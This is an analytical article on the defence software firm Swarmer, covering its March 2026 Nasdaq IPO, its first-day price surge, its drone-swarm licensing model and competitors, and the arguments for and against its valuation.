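# Swarmer's Nasdaq debut of March 2026

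## Swarmer and its first two days on Nasdaq

Swarmer, Inc. is a defence software company based in Austin, Texas, with technical teams in Ukraine, Poland and Estonia. Its software lets one person direct a group of military drones, and the company says Ukrainian forces have used the software in combat since April 2024. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 17 March 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO), in which it sold shares to the public for the first time, at a fixed price of $5 each. The shares closed that day at $31, 520% above the offer price, and a day later they cost $55.

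### What the company sells

A small military drone normally needs one pilot, who watches a video feed and steers by hand for the whole flight. An army with ten thousand drones and five hundred trained pilots can therefore fly only five hundred drones at once. Serhii Kupriienko, one of Swarmer's two founders, based the company's case on this limit. He argued in Scroll.media's *Swarmer raises $15M* (2025) that Western democracies should be able to deploy every drone they can produce and "not be constrained by the number of trained pilots".

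Swarmer makes software for drone swarms, in which several drones share information and divide tasks among themselves without needing a pilot each. The Kyiv Independent wrote in 2025 that the operator only chooses targets and authorises strikes. Swarmer OS (called Trident OS in coverage of the IPO) runs on the drone itself, Swarmer AI coordinates the group, and Swarmer UI is the operator's screen. The company makes no drones. When it filed for the IPO, Swarmer wrote that its customers are mainly drone manufacturers, who license the software and build it into their own machines.

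In Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drone swarm startup Swarmer raises $18 mn* (2025), Kupriienko estimated that one operator could potentially handle 20 or more drones, though the numbers in practice had been lower so far. He explained that the software was not the main limit because every drone still needs a team to carry, prepare and check it, which means a swarm needs fewer pilots but not fewer ground crews. Five months later, *Swarmer Stock Rockets 520% In Nasdaq Debut* (Sri, 2026) put the number at up to 690 drones per operator. That is so far from the practice Kupriienko described that it is safer to read it as a technical ceiling than as a description of any unit at the front.

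The system also appears to reduce training time. Kupriienko told Euromaidan Press that someone fresh out of school can master it in half an hour, while an experienced pilot needs a few hours because pilots ask more "what if" questions. These are a founder's estimates of his own product, but if they are roughly right, an army needs fewer operators and can also replace them quickly.

### Founders and early money

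Kupriienko dates the first tests of the technology to 2020. He and Alex Fink founded the company in May 2023 as a Delaware corporation, the usual choice for start-ups seeking American investors, and $70,000 of personal money funded initial development. Soon afterwards, the company received backing from D3, a fund with ties to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Green Flag Ventures, an American fund that invests in Ukrainian start-ups.

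Swarmer's funding stayed small for some time. News came in August 2024 that it had received 2 million hryvnias (about $50,000) and backing from Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme. That September it raised $2.7 million in a seed round, the first formal sale of shares to outside investors, led by the American defence technology company R-G.AI, AIN (2024) reported. Exactly a year later Swarmer announced a $15 million Series A, the larger round that typically comes next, led by Broadband Capital Investments. By Kupriienko's count, the round took more than a hundred meetings with investors.

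That was the largest single investment in a Ukrainian defence company since Russia's full-scale invasion of 2022. According to Brave1 figures in Kyiv Post's *Swarmer’s Drone AI Developer Price per Share Zooms to 8x Increase*, more than 50 Ukrainian defence start-ups raised just over $105 million in 2025, so Swarmer received about a seventh of the total. Forbes valued the company at between $35 million and $70 million. Its staff grew from 45 that October to 62 at the IPO, according to *Swarmer*, a profile by the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital.

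Kupriienko had already told Euromaidan Press that he expected Swarmer either to be bought by a large company or to go public. Few Ukrainian arms firms could have chosen the stock market. The Kyiv Independent (2026) pointed out that Swarmer had an American legal entity and Western investors, and as a software maker it avoided some of the problems that Ukraine's export controls cause for weapons manufacturers. The mobile operator Kyivstar had joined Nasdaq in 2025 by merging with a listed shell company, whereas Swarmer took the conventional route of selling new shares.

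### How the offering worked

The public part of that route took six weeks. On 2 February 2026, Swarmer filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Its main part is the prospectus, a legal document that describes the company, its accounts and its risks. Erik Prince, the non-executive chairman, wrote the letter to investors at the front. The February filing did not include a share price or the number of shares for sale, and Swarmer could not sell any shares until the registration took effect.

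On 19 February, Swarmer set terms to sell 3 million shares at $4 to $6 each (Renaissance Capital, *Autonomous drone operating software firm Swarmer sets terms for $15 million IPO*, 2026). A price range gives the bookrunner, the bank that prices an IPO and sells its shares, a figure to discuss with investors before it sets the final price. Lucid Capital Markets was the only bookrunner. On 16 March, the registration took effect and the IPO was priced at $5 a share, for a total of $15 million.

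The $5 price was the midpoint of the range. Banks often price at the top of the range or raise the range when investors ask for many times the shares available, but Lucid did neither. Either the investors it approached showed only ordinary interest, or the bank and the company preferred a cautious price. The public documents do not show which.

Lucid also held a 30-day option to buy another 450,000 shares from Swarmer at the offer price, less its commission. Such an option lets a bank sell more shares than the basic offering contains. If the price then falls, the bank buys the extra shares in the market, which helps support the price. If the price rises, it buys them from the company. With the stock trading at several times $5, Lucid bought all 450,000, bringing the total to 3.45 million shares and $17.25 million, according to Mintz, the law firm that represented Swarmer.

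Swarmer paid its underwriter 6% of this, or about $1.0 million, according to its prospectus (Swarmer, 2026), leaving $16.2 million before other costs. It reported net proceeds of about $14.7 million in its closing announcement (Swarmer, 2026), so other expenses must have been about $1.5 million. In total, the listing cost almost 15% of the money raised. Swarmer planned to spend the net proceeds on staff, product development, integration with manufacturers' drones and general running costs.

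All the shares in the offering were new shares sold by Swarmer. Once trading began, investors were buying from other investors, so the company earned nothing from the rise. At the first day's closing price of $31, the 3.45 million shares in the offering would have sold for about $107 million. Scroll.media took the rally as a sign of conservative pricing, and Kyiv Post repeated that view. They may be right, but the closing price is only what the last buyer paid, possibly for a few hundred shares, and does not prove that investors would have bought the whole offering at that price.

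Selling new shares also causes dilution, which means that each existing shareholder owns a smaller share of the company. Options and warrants, which are rights to buy new shares later at a set price, can cause further dilution when holders use them. A pre-funded warrant has a set price near zero, so its holder has almost no reason not to use it.

These rights complicate market value, the figure that most news reports lead with. Market value is the share price times the number of shares, and sources count shares differently. Bloomberg reported that Swarmer was worth just over $60 million at $5 a share. Renaissance Capital put it at $117 million at the same price because it used a "fully diluted" count, which includes shares not yet issued. The public float is narrower, covering only the shares that outside investors can trade. It is often a small part of the total after an IPO because founders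 and early backers commonly agree not to sell for some months.

### 17 and 18 March

The investors Lucid had chosen got their shares at $5. Everyone else had to wait for the first trade on Nasdaq on Tuesday 17 March, which was at $12.50, 150% above the offer price. The stock then fell by about a tenth, and Nasdaq halted trading in it less than a minute after the opening. Exchanges impose these short pauses, called volatility halts, when a share's price moves too far too fast, so that traders can reassess and place new orders. Several more halts followed as the price rose.

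At the day's high of $40 the gain stood at 700%, and Swarmer's market value approached $500 million on the Bloomberg data in Invezz's *Swarmer stock soars 700% in blockbuster AI drone IPO debut* (2026). The close at $31 still meant a value above $380 million, on the narrower share count. In trading after hours the price reached $44. On Wednesday the stock opened at $40, went as high as $65.04 and closed at $55, up 77% on the day and 1,000% on the offer price. Alaric Securities (2026), a brokerage, published the daily figures:

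| | Open | High | Low | Close | Close against $5 offer | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | $12.50 | $40.00 | $11.25 | $31.00 | +520% | 12.3 million |
| 18 March | $40.00 | $65.04 | $38.55 | $55.00 | +1,000% | 22.1 million |

Only investors who received shares in the offering and held them until Tuesday's close made the 520% gain reported in headlines. Investors who bought at the opening trade had gained 148% by then, while those who bought at the day's high had lost more than a fifth.

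News reports that week often compared Swarmer with Newsmax, the American conservative news broadcaster that went public in March 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Drone Software Stock Jumps 520% in Best IPO Since Newsmax* (2026), no US stock had performed so well on its debut in nearly a year, measured by percentage gain from the offer price. Newsmax gained more than 700% on its first day, against Swarmer's 520%, according to Renaissance Capital data in Argaam's *AI drone firm Swarmer surges over 500% on Nasdaq debut* (2026). Over two days, Newsmax gained 2,230% and Swarmer 1,000%, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tiny AI Drone Technology Company Surges 1,000% in Two Days* (2026). Some outlets stretched the comparison. Mugglehead's *Autonomous drone software specialist 'Swarmer' has immensely successful IPO* ranked the debut second only to Newsmax among the strongest of "recent years",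 although Bloomberg's comparison covered less than twelve months. Percentage gains also don't reflect the size of an offering, so a company that sells $15 million of stock can post an enormous gain on sums that would hardly move a large listing.

### The market that week

Swarmer went public at a very favourable time. The United States and Israel were at war in Iran, governments across the Middle East were buying weapons, and American defence stocks were doing very well that March. The IPO market was also recovering after some weak years, and a month earlier David Solomon, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, had predicted a surge in listings. According to Argaam, another attraction was that American firms hoped to fill the gap left by a federal ban on drone imports.

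Within defence, small drone companies drew particular attention. Schrater observed in *Swarmer (SWMR) Pops in Trading Debut as Drones Transform War* that the fighting in Iran had shown that cheap drones could do severe damage and slip past existing interceptors. Drones already dominated the war between Russia and Ukraine. On the day of the debut, Fink, by then Swarmer's chief executive, also attributed demand to the wars and said that drones caused over 70% of battlefield casualties.

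Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at the brokerage Interactive Brokers, told Bloomberg that Swarmer was hitting "some of the most important buzzwords in the market right now". He thought that anything involving artificial intelligence drew attention, and that a drone company using it drew more during a drone war. His remark explains why people wanted to buy the stock that week but has no bearing on what the company was worth. The same could be said of most of the commentary about Iran.

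Swarmer's stock fell 30% on Friday to $36.71, according to Bloomberg Law's *Drone Tech Maker’s 1,000% Surge Shows Latest Wall Street Fad* (2026), but was still more than seven times the offer price. Investors and commentators have variously explained the earlier jump as a rush into a fashionable theme that lifted a good company, a weak one, or one whose shares were hard to buy.

The favourable explanation for the price rise is that $5 a share was too low for a company with a fast-growing market and software that had a long record of combat missions. Sceptics answer that Swarmer's 2025 revenue was far too small to justify a value in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The remaining explanation is that too few shares were for sale, so a burst of buying that a larger offering would have absorbed sent the price up several times over.

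## The case for a high valuation

Investors who thought $5 a share was too low could point first to the shortage of drone pilots. A company whose software made most pilots unnecessary could collect a fee on a large part of the world's military drones.

The argument for a high valuation is that drones are becoming cheap and interchangeable, so less of the profit goes to the firms that build them. Armies buy from many of these firms at once and need software that runs on every drone they buy. Each combat mission produces data that improves the software, and better software wins more users, who fly more missions. Each extra copy of the software costs almost nothing to supply, so most of the revenue from it is profit. If all of this is true, Swarmer's small past revenue is a poor guide to its value, because shareholders own part of what may become the standard system in a very large market.

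Erik Prince put this case to investors in the letter that opens Swarmer's March 2026 prospectus. He wrote that he had evaluated many inventions that looked good in tests and then failed in the field, and that Swarmer stood out because Ukrainian forces used it in combat. He also stressed that the company does not depend on any single drone, supplier or generation of hardware. In May, Fink told analysts that he wanted Swarmer to become the software that manufacturers embed by default, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Swarmer Q1 2026 Earnings Report* (2026). That would be a strong position, because replacing a system is slow and expensive once manufacturers have built it into their drones and soldiers have trained on it.

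### What Swarmer charges

Swarmer's prospectus lists licences at $250 to $6,000 per drone. White-label systems, which a manufacturer sells under its own brand, cost $750 to $30,000. A set of ten drones costs about $45,000, or $4,500 each.

Licence prices vary widely, partly because customers can buy different amounts of software. Fink told analysts that Swarmer OS alone provides encryption, secure messages between drones and video for several viewers. The full package adds autonomy. A customer can start with the basic version and upgrade later, even after the drones have reached the front, so a cheap licence may lead to a more expensive one.

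Swarmer generally books licence revenue when a customer activates the software and spreads the support portion over the support period, so it earns most of its money once per drone. To maintain its revenue, it has to license software for new drones every year, whereas a company selling yearly subscriptions only has to keep its customers. This is less of a weakness in wartime because armies constantly lose small drones and buy replacements. If the licence is lost with the drone, the replacement needs a new licence.

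The claim that an extra licence costs almost nothing is roughly right. Management expects a gross margin of about 80% once sales are large, according to Investing.com's page *Swarmer Inc (SWMR)*, which means the direct costs of supplying the product would take about 20 cents of each dollar of sales. That margin is normal for software and much higher than most manufacturers achieve.

Integration is a bigger expense, because each drone model has its own radio, flight controller and sensors, and engineers have to make the software work with all of them. Swarmer pays this expense once per model, however many drones the manufacturer builds, so one model that sells 50,000 drones is far more profitable than fifty that sell 1,000 each. This helps explain why Fink has moved the company towards two types of drone that manufacturers build in large numbers: first-person-view drones, which pilots fly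 through a camera on the nose, and interceptors, which destroy other drones in the air.

### How many licences justify $380 million

Investors often value a company without profits at a multiple of its annual sales. Ten times sales is a generous multiple, but fast-growing software companies reach it. At that multiple, Swarmer would need sales of $38 million a year to justify its $380 million value at the end of its first day of trading. The table shows how many units Swarmer would have to sell each year at different prices, and compares that number with the 4 million drones a year that, according to Contrary Research, Ukraine has committed to making.

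| Product and price | Units a year for $38 million | Share of 4 million drones |
|---|---|---|
| Licence at $250 | 152,000 | 3.8% |
| Licence at $1,000 | 38,000 | 1.0% |
| Licence at $6,000 | 6,300 | 0.2% |
| White-label system at $750 | 50,700 | 1.3% |
| White-label system at $30,000 | 1,270 | 0.03% |

These percentages are the best argument for the valuation. Even if Swarmer charged its lowest licence price and sold nothing outside Ukraine, it would need its software on fewer than one in 25 of the country's drones.

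However, most of those 4 million drones are very cheap. A basic first-person-view drone costs a few hundred dollars, so a $250 licence could raise its price by half, and a $6,000 licence would make no sense. The expensive licences suit bombers, long-range drones and boats, which armies buy in far smaller numbers. Swarmer could therefore charge a high price or sell a huge number of licences, but probably not both for the same type of drone.

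Swarmer's largest contract suggests that its licences sell for a low price. In May 2026, the Kyiv manufacturer Meta Bureau agreed to pay $2.86 million for more than 16,000 licences for its SkyKnight bombers and other drones (dev.ua, *Ukrainian drone manufacturer SkyKnight will purchase AI licenses from Swarmer*). That is less than $180 per licence, below the bottom of the price list, because most of the drones will carry only Swarmer OS. At this price, Swarmer would have to sell about 213,000 licences a year to bring in $38 million. If Meta Bureau bought every optional upgrade, the average price would rise to around $830 and the number needed would fall to 46,000. The valuation therefore depends heavily on customers paying for autonomy after they have tried the basic software.

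Swarmer's required sales look harder to reach when compared with Western orders than with Ukrainian production. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Auterion, a rival software company, $50 million to supply 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian drones, or about $1,500 per kit, including the onboard computer. Auterion also agreed that year to license its software for around 25,000 drones made by Thunder Tiger, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Both were major deals for the industry. At $1,000 per licence, Swarmer would need to sell slightly more licences every year than the number of kits in the Pentagon deal, and at $250 it would need to sell more than four times as many.

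The sales required also depend on the share count. Using Renaissance Capital's fully diluted count, Swarmer's valuation is $117 million at the offer price and about $725 million at $31. At the same multiple, the higher valuation requires $72.5 million in annual sales, or 290,000 licences at $250 each.

### Whether the value is in the software

Many people outside Swarmer agree that drones are becoming a commodity. On 2 December 2026, the Finnish defence company Patria and the European AI firm NestAI presented SWARMR, a mixed group of reconnaissance and strike drones under one operator. The drones navigate by camera when an enemy jams satellite navigation, and keep coordinating if they lose contact with the ground. Nexithon Technologies, in *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026), argued that the airframes are the commodity and that the value lies in being able to keep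 updating the software. The article also noted that an army has to certify new behaviour before using it, so a supplier that cannot get updates approved quickly has only made a one-time sale. Swarmer faces the same difficulty.

Investors have nevertheless continued to put large sums into hardware. In November 2026, the American public safety company Axon announced a $1.2 billion investment in the drone manufacturer Skydio (Page, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*, 2026). Skydio develops its drones and their autonomy together, which is the opposite of Swarmer's model. Swarmer has since moved some way towards Skydio's approach, announcing that it intends to sell complete systems directly, including ground robots (Swarmer, *Swarmer Provides Additional Details on Pending Acquisition of Ratel Robotics*, 2026). The company would have less reason to start making machines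 if software captured most of the value.

Software for cheap drones can be cheap too. Auterion's operating system is a commercial version of PX4, a free autopilot that many drone makers already use, so basic flight control is about as much of a commodity as the airframe. Swarmer has to earn its money from software that runs on top of flight control, mainly to coordinate drones and make decisions without a pilot.

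### The need for one system across many makers

The case for shared software is strong in Ukraine, where a single brigade may fly drones from many small manufacturers. If each type has its own controls, soldiers have to learn them all, and drones from different makers cannot easily work together. According to Sri, Fink told Schwab Network that Swarmer's software can run on anything unmanned with a processor and a radio, including boats, ground vehicles and launchers.

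Fink sees particular demand for interceptors. To stop an incoming drone, an army has to detect it, pass on its position, guide an interceptor towards it and confirm the hit. If one interceptor misses, another has to take over its target within seconds. Fink told analysts that in Ukraine very experienced people connect these steps by hand, and that most other countries have no interceptor pilots at all. Those countries would have to buy software that does the whole job. This is the most convincing part of the argument for demand outside Ukraine, since a country can buy interceptors much faster than it can train people to fly them.

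Auterion makes almost the same pitch as Swarmer. Lorenz Meier, its founder and chief executive, told Resilience Media that the company was focused on swarms of drones from different manufacturers, with common software and electronics that customers can add to existing drones. Its swarm product, Nemyx, was released in September 2025 and works with the same small computer that Auterion supplied in its guidance kits, so the company can offer swarming to customers who already own its hardware. Swarmer hopes to upgrade Swarmer OS customers in the same way, but Auterion starts with tens of thousands more units.

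Larger companies sell shared software too. Shield AI makes Hivemind, an autonomy package that customers can install on existing aircraft such as the jet-powered MQ-20 Avenger drone, according to Sacra. Anduril's Lattice coordinates swarms and supports Replicator, the Pentagon's programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. Germany's Helsing has a contract worth hundreds of millions of euros for electronic warfare on the Eurofighter jet. Palladyne AI, which like Swarmer trades on Nasdaq, sells software for coordinating drones and other robots. Swarm Aero is still developing aircraft for massed long-range strikes and hopes to fly its Gamera in 2027, according to Shephard's *AFA 2026* (2026).

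Swarmer's backers can fairly reply that much of this work concerns aircraft that cost millions of dollars. Software written for a jet may be too expensive or too demanding for a drone with a tiny processor that will fly once. Swarmer has worked with small, cheap drones from the start, and its lowest prices suit them. This reply holds for Helsing's Eurofighter contract and Hivemind on the Avenger, but not for Auterion, whose kits go on the same drones Swarmer is targeting.

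Governments may also prefer domestic suppliers. Norway's army has received its first swarm drones, with software based on research at FFI, the state defence research institute (FFI, *The Army has received its first swarm drones*). Britain's defence ministry gave the first phase of its Software Defined Swarms contract to a group led by Applied Intuition UK (Halldale, *Applied Intuition UK to Lead MOD Drone Swarm Testbed Programme*, 2026). That phase pays for a test bed, so other companies may still supply the software that British units eventually use. Finland has Patria and NestAI. All three countries want swarms, which supports the argument that demand exists, but none had to buy from Swarmer.

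Armies have good reason to keep such software under national control, since it handles their targets and communications. This will probably lead to several standards, each backed by a few countries, and a smaller market for each supplier than the worldwide number of drones suggests. Swarmer has tried to get around this problem by working with local partners. In Japan, the internet company Rakuten agreed in May 2026 to be its exclusive distributor, and Swarmer demonstrated small drones there that searched for a target and struck it autonomously.

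### Who else has combat data

The data argument matters most for the valuation because it explains why competitors should fail to catch up. As Prince and Fink described it, drone missions produce telemetry (position, speed and the drone's condition), sensor readings and operator reports. Engineers use these records to find out what went wrong, such as jamming that cut the link between two drones. They then correct the software, retrain the models that depend on the data and send out an update, which is tested in combat on the next missions. Prince called this a "compounding advantage" that laboratories and simulations cannot reproduce.

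Fink told analysts that the data came from more than 100,000 combat missions by nearly 50 military units, though that count does not measure the data's quality. The trade publication DroneXL (2026) concluded that no competitor without combat exposure could match the dataset. This is plausible, because Russian jamming changes from month to month and a company that tests only at home will learn of each change late. But the advantage does not protect Swarmer from the several rivals that also have combat exposure.

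Auterion is again the most important of them. Meier told Resilience Media that Ukrainian forces already used its swarm software on the battlefield. The Robot Report also described its technology as part of autonomous drone operations in active combat. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Auterion Airlogix JV's UAVs for Ukraine to include swarming capability* that Auterion's joint venture with the Ukrainian firm Airlogix plans to supply Ukraine's armed forces with thousands of drones that can run Nemyx.

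Ukrainian companies have comparable experience, and Fink himself gave some of the best evidence of it. Introducing Swarmer's partners for an interceptor kit, he told analysts that software from NORDA Dynamics had flown on more than 60,000 drones and that X-Drone had delivered more than 70,000 drone systems to the front. The number of drones can differ from the number of missions, since a reusable bomber can fly dozens. But an attack drone usually flies once, so 60,000 drones could mean close to 60,000 missions. In quantity alone, NORDA's experience is of the same order as Swarmer's.

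Ukraine also shares battlefield data with companies. This weakens the argument further, because a newcomer can train software to recognise a tank or an incoming drone without flying any missions.

The backers' best reply is that data on guiding one drone differs from data on coordinating a swarm. NORDA's software and Auterion's kits handle terminal guidance, which steers one drone through the last stretch to its target after jamming has cut off the pilot, and shared images of vehicles help with the same task. Neither the guidance data nor the images show how a group of drones should divide up targets, or what the others should do when one goes down. Only swarms that fly in combat produce records of that, and Ukrainian forces had used Swarmer's software for 17 months before Auterion introduced Nemyx.

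This reply is reasonable, but it limits the advantage to missions in which several drones actually coordinated, and the total of 100,000 does not show how many of those there were. The large orders so far, for the Pentagon's 33,000 kits and NORDA's 60,000 drones, were for single-drone guidance. Demand for swarming at that scale is still mostly a forecast.

Combat data also loses value over time. Fink acknowledged in May that some of Swarmer's early revenue came from types of drone that had become less relevant as the war changed. Records from those drones must have become less useful too, at least for navigation and jamming. A lead in data therefore lasts only while Swarmer flies more missions than its rivals on the drones that armies currently use. If Auterion's swarm-capable drones arrive in the thousands, Auterion could quickly build a more recent dataset.

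### What investors paid for rivals

Auterion is also the most useful comparison for the price. It raised $130 million in September 2025 at a valuation just above $600 million (Lunden, *Auterion Raises $130M on a Valuation 'North of $600M'*, 2025). DroneXL (2025) considered the valuation reasonable because Auterion's sales were running at $100 million a year. Its investors therefore paid about six times annual sales. At the same multiple, Swarmer's $380 million valuation would require around $63 million a year in sales, or 253,000 licences at $250 each.

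Swarmer had about $310,000 of revenue in 2025, less than 1/300th of Auterion's. At its first closing price, it was worth more than 60% of Auterion's valuation six months earlier, and the next day's close of $55 took it to about $675 million, above that valuation. The revenue gap is far too large for backers to justify these prices by arguing that defence stocks had risen in the meantime and that a listed share is worth more because its owner can sell it at any time. To prefer Swarmer at $55 a share, an investor had to believe that it would overtake Auterion, which had a similar product, combat use in the same war and far more customers.

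The industry's largest companies are less useful comparisons. Sacra put Anduril's value at $28 billion, an old figure that is still more than 70 times Swarmer's value on its first day of trading. It shows how much investors will pay for a leader in military autonomy. But Anduril also builds aircraft and other weapons, and just one of its autonomy contracts, with US Special Operations Command, was worth $86 million. That is more than twice the annual revenue Swarmer would need to justify its first-day value at ten times revenue.

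The backers' case is much stronger at the offer price. At $5 a share, Swarmer was worth just over $60 million on the narrower share count, so a valuation of ten times sales would require about $6 million in annual revenue. It could reach that with 24,000 licences at $250 or 6,000 at $1,000, fewer than Auterion agreed to supply to Thunder Tiger alone. An investor who accepted only part of the argument about software and data could reasonably have thought $5 was cheap. At $31, the same investor needed Swarmer to win an order on the scale of the Pentagon's kit order every year.

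## The case that the accounts did not support the price

Swarmer's revenue was $329,410 in 2024 and $309,920 in 2025, a fall of 6%. The 2025 figure equals about 1,240 licences at the lowest list price, or just under seven of the ten-drone sets that Swarmer prices at $45,000 each. A company this small can still be worth a great deal if its sales are about to grow quickly, so sceptics needed more evidence than low revenue, and the accounts contained some.

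### Where the losses came from

Swarmer's running costs were about $5.4 million in 2025, more than $17 for every dollar of revenue, which left an operating loss of $5.1 million. Costs rose because the company was expanding its research and preparing to go public, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Registration Filing summary* (2026). A loss like this is normal for a software start-up that has just raised $15 million, and its investors presumably expected Swarmer to spend the money.

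The net loss, which also includes financing items, was much larger at $8.5 million. About $3.5 million of it came from revaluing convertible agreements, under which early investors had paid cash for the right to receive shares later. A company may have to record such an agreement as a liability, at the current value of the promised shares. If an investor paid $100,000 and a later funding round makes the promised shares worth $300,000, the company records a $200,000 loss, although it has spent no cash.

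This kind of loss grows when a company becomes more valuable, so it is weak evidence that Swarmer was in trouble. It does reflect a real cost to the other shareholders, because the early investors' cheap shares dilute their stakes. But the operating loss is a better measure of how fast Swarmer was using up its money.

Without the revaluation, the net loss would have been about $5 million, still more than twice the $2.1 million of 2024, and revenue was not growing. The stock-data site Simply Wall St gave Swarmer zero out of six for past performance and calculated that its earnings had been falling by 312% a year, while the software industry's had been rising by 24%. Those figures make the business look worse than it was, because they include the revaluation and cover a very short history, though the score would have been poor anyway.

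### One customer

Nearly all of the revenue came from one customer, Smart Machinery Solutions, which took a licence from Swarmer in June 2024. Swarmer has said it expects no new orders from this customer.

For a sceptic, Swarmer's reliance on one manufacturer is worse than the fall in revenue. A company with $310,000 of sales from thirty small customers could hope that most of them would buy again and that some would buy more. Swarmer had to replace almost all its income with sales to other manufacturers before it could grow. One manufacturer's willingness to pay is also weak evidence that Swarmer's software could become a standard across many makers' drones.

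Swarmer's dependence on one customer for nearly all its revenue gives its backers a partial defence, because the yearly total mostly reflects when that customer needed licences. Revenue fell by $19,490, about the price of 78 licences at $250 each, so the fall gives almost no indication of whether demand for the product was rising or falling. The two years of accounts are better evidence that Swarmer had barely begun selling than that it had tried to sell widely and failed.

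Sceptics can still point out that Swarmer's software was heavily used at the front but had earned little. Swarmer counted more than 100,000 combat missions by the time of the IPO, and its combined revenue for 2024 and 2025 comes to about $6 per mission, although it charges per drone. In his letter to investors, Erik Prince conceded that they were "rightly skeptical of unproven claims" and offered the missions as proof. The missions may prove that the software works, but whether manufacturers would pay enough for it was still unproven in March 2026.

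### Weak financial controls

Swarmer also admitted to weaknesses in its financial controls, the checks meant to keep its accounts accurate. One weakness concerned the period in which it records revenue from a sale.

Businesses like Swarmer can find it difficult to assign revenue to the right year. A manufacturer might sign a contract in October, receive the software in December and activate it in January, with support continuing for another year. Swarmer generally books the licence portion at activation, so it needs reliable records of when each customer activated the software. If it recorded 100 licences at $1,000 each in December instead of January, it would add $100,000 to the wrong year. That error would be negligible at a large company, but it would change Swarmer's annual revenue by about a third.

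Many young companies report similar problems when they go public, often because they have only a few accountants, none of whom has worked under SEC rules. The admission means that investors should be careful about reading a trend into small changes from one period to the next, whether the quarter was good or bad, but it is not evidence that Swarmer misstated its sales.

Swarmer also gets less outside checking than a larger company would. Its prospectus describes it as an "emerging growth company", a legal category that lets newer companies follow lighter reporting rules. These rules do not require an auditor's opinion on the company's financial controls, so investors depend mainly on management to report whether it has fixed the problems.

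### Could Swarmer run out of money?

In its February 2026 filing for the IPO, Swarmer warned of substantial doubt about its ability to continue as a going concern, meaning a business that can keep operating and pay its debts as they fall due, without additional funding. American accounting rules require managers to consider this for the year after they issue the accounts. Managers generally cannot count money from a share sale that has not happened yet, since investors might not buy. The warning therefore assumed that Swarmer would raise no money from the IPO.

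Swarmer had $9.3 million in cash at the end of 2025, enough to cover almost two years of operating losses at that year's rate, but it probably planned to spend much faster. Its operating expenses reached $4.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2026). At that rate the cash would have lasted about six months, although some of the expense was a one-time cost of the IPO.

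The offering then brought in about $14.7 million. In May, management wrote that it had enough money for at least the next twelve months, and it repeated this in August, according to Quartr's *Swarmer (SWMR) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026). In June, Swarmer issued another prospectus that lists "substantial doubt" about the company's survival as a risk and also gives management's view that the cash will last twelve months.

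These statements conflict less than they seem to. The risk section of a prospectus covers what might go wrong, and companies have a legal incentive to leave old warnings in because shareholders can sue over an undisclosed danger. The twelve-month estimate deserves more weight because it is management's judgment of the company's actual position after receiving the IPO money. The February warning was serious until the offering closed. Since then, the danger has depended on Swarmer spending faster than it sells and failing to raise more money.

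The jump in the share price made that failure less likely. To raise $15 million at $5 a share, Swarmer had to sell 3 million new shares, but at $31 it would need to sell only about 484,000. A company whose stock trades far above what its accounts support can sell shares to fund several more years of losses, as long as it does so before the price falls. The going-concern warning is therefore one of the weaker arguments against the price, and shareholders had more reason to worry about dilution than about bankruptcy.

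Cash did not support the price either. Swarmer's cash at the end of 2025 plus the net proceeds of the IPO came to about $24 million, or a little under $2 a share on the narrower share count. That was more than a third of the offer price, but about 6% of a $31 share price. Buyers at $31 were paying the other 94% for sales that Swarmer had not yet made.

### The price as a multiple of revenue

The sceptics' simplest argument is that Swarmer's market value was too high for its revenue. At the first day's close, the company was worth $380 million, about 1,200 times its 2025 revenue. Investors in Auterion had paid about six times that company's revenue.

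Much of Swarmer's value lay in contracts whose revenue it had not yet booked. These contracts, which it called firm commitments, totaled $16.3 million at the time of the IPO. The table compares the company's market value with both figures, first using the narrower share count and then Renaissance Capital's fully diluted count.

| Share price | Market value, narrower count | Times 2025 revenue | Times firm commitments | Market value, fully diluted | Times 2025 revenue | Times firm commitments |
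|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $62 million | 200 | 3.8 | $117 million | 380 | 7.2 |
| $31 | $383 million | 1,200 | 23 | $725 million | 2,300 | 44 |
| $55 | $679 million | 2,200 | 42 | $1.29 billion | 4,200 | 79 |

The $16.3 million in commitments brings the multiple at $31 down from 1,200 to 23, but this makes the shares look less expensive than they were. Investors normally divide by one year of sales, and a contract can take several years to deliver. If Swarmer booked the commitments evenly over two years, the multiple would be 47 on the narrower share count and 89 on the fully diluted one.

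The multiple of 1,200 means little by itself, because a single order can change it greatly when revenue is close to zero. If Swarmer had signed and delivered its $2.86 million contract with Meta Bureau in 2025, instead of agreeing to it in May 2026, the multiple would have been about 120 with the same software and staff. Young drug companies often go public with no revenue, so the ratio cannot be calculated, and investors value them on the chance that a treatment will succeed.

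At the $5 offer price, Swarmer was already worth 200 times its 2025 revenue. Forbes's earlier valuation of $35 million to $70 million was 113 to 226 times that revenue. Few people called these valuations absurd, but anyone who rejects $31 only because of the 2025 revenue ought to reject them too.

A better test is how fast Swarmer would have to grow. At ten times sales, a $380 million valuation requires $38 million in annual revenue, about 123 times what Swarmer made in 2025. If sales doubled every year, Swarmer would reach that level in 2032, but an investor who bought at $31 would have earned nothing if the company was still worth $380 million. For the investor to earn 15% a year over those seven years, Swarmer would have to be worth about $1 billion, which at the same multiple means sales of about $101 million. Revenue would have to grow by about 130% a year, and by more if Swarmer issued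 new shares.

Some software companies have grown that quickly from a tiny base, so the price was not impossible to justify. But Swarmer would have to become one of those rare successes, and even then a buyer at $31 would earn only an ordinary return.

### What the sceptics wrote

On 20 March, DroneXL published a sceptical assessment by a writer who had followed Swarmer since the previous October and admired its combat record. But he called the rise in its share price "a market signal, not a valuation", because the company had less than $350,000 of annual revenue and investors could only put a price on its future contracts. He argued that anyone who bought at $65 needed the commitments to turn into revenue smoothly and then to grow. He doubted that this would be easy, since defence purchases take a long time, governments renegotiate, and commitments that a prospectus calls firm are often less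 so.

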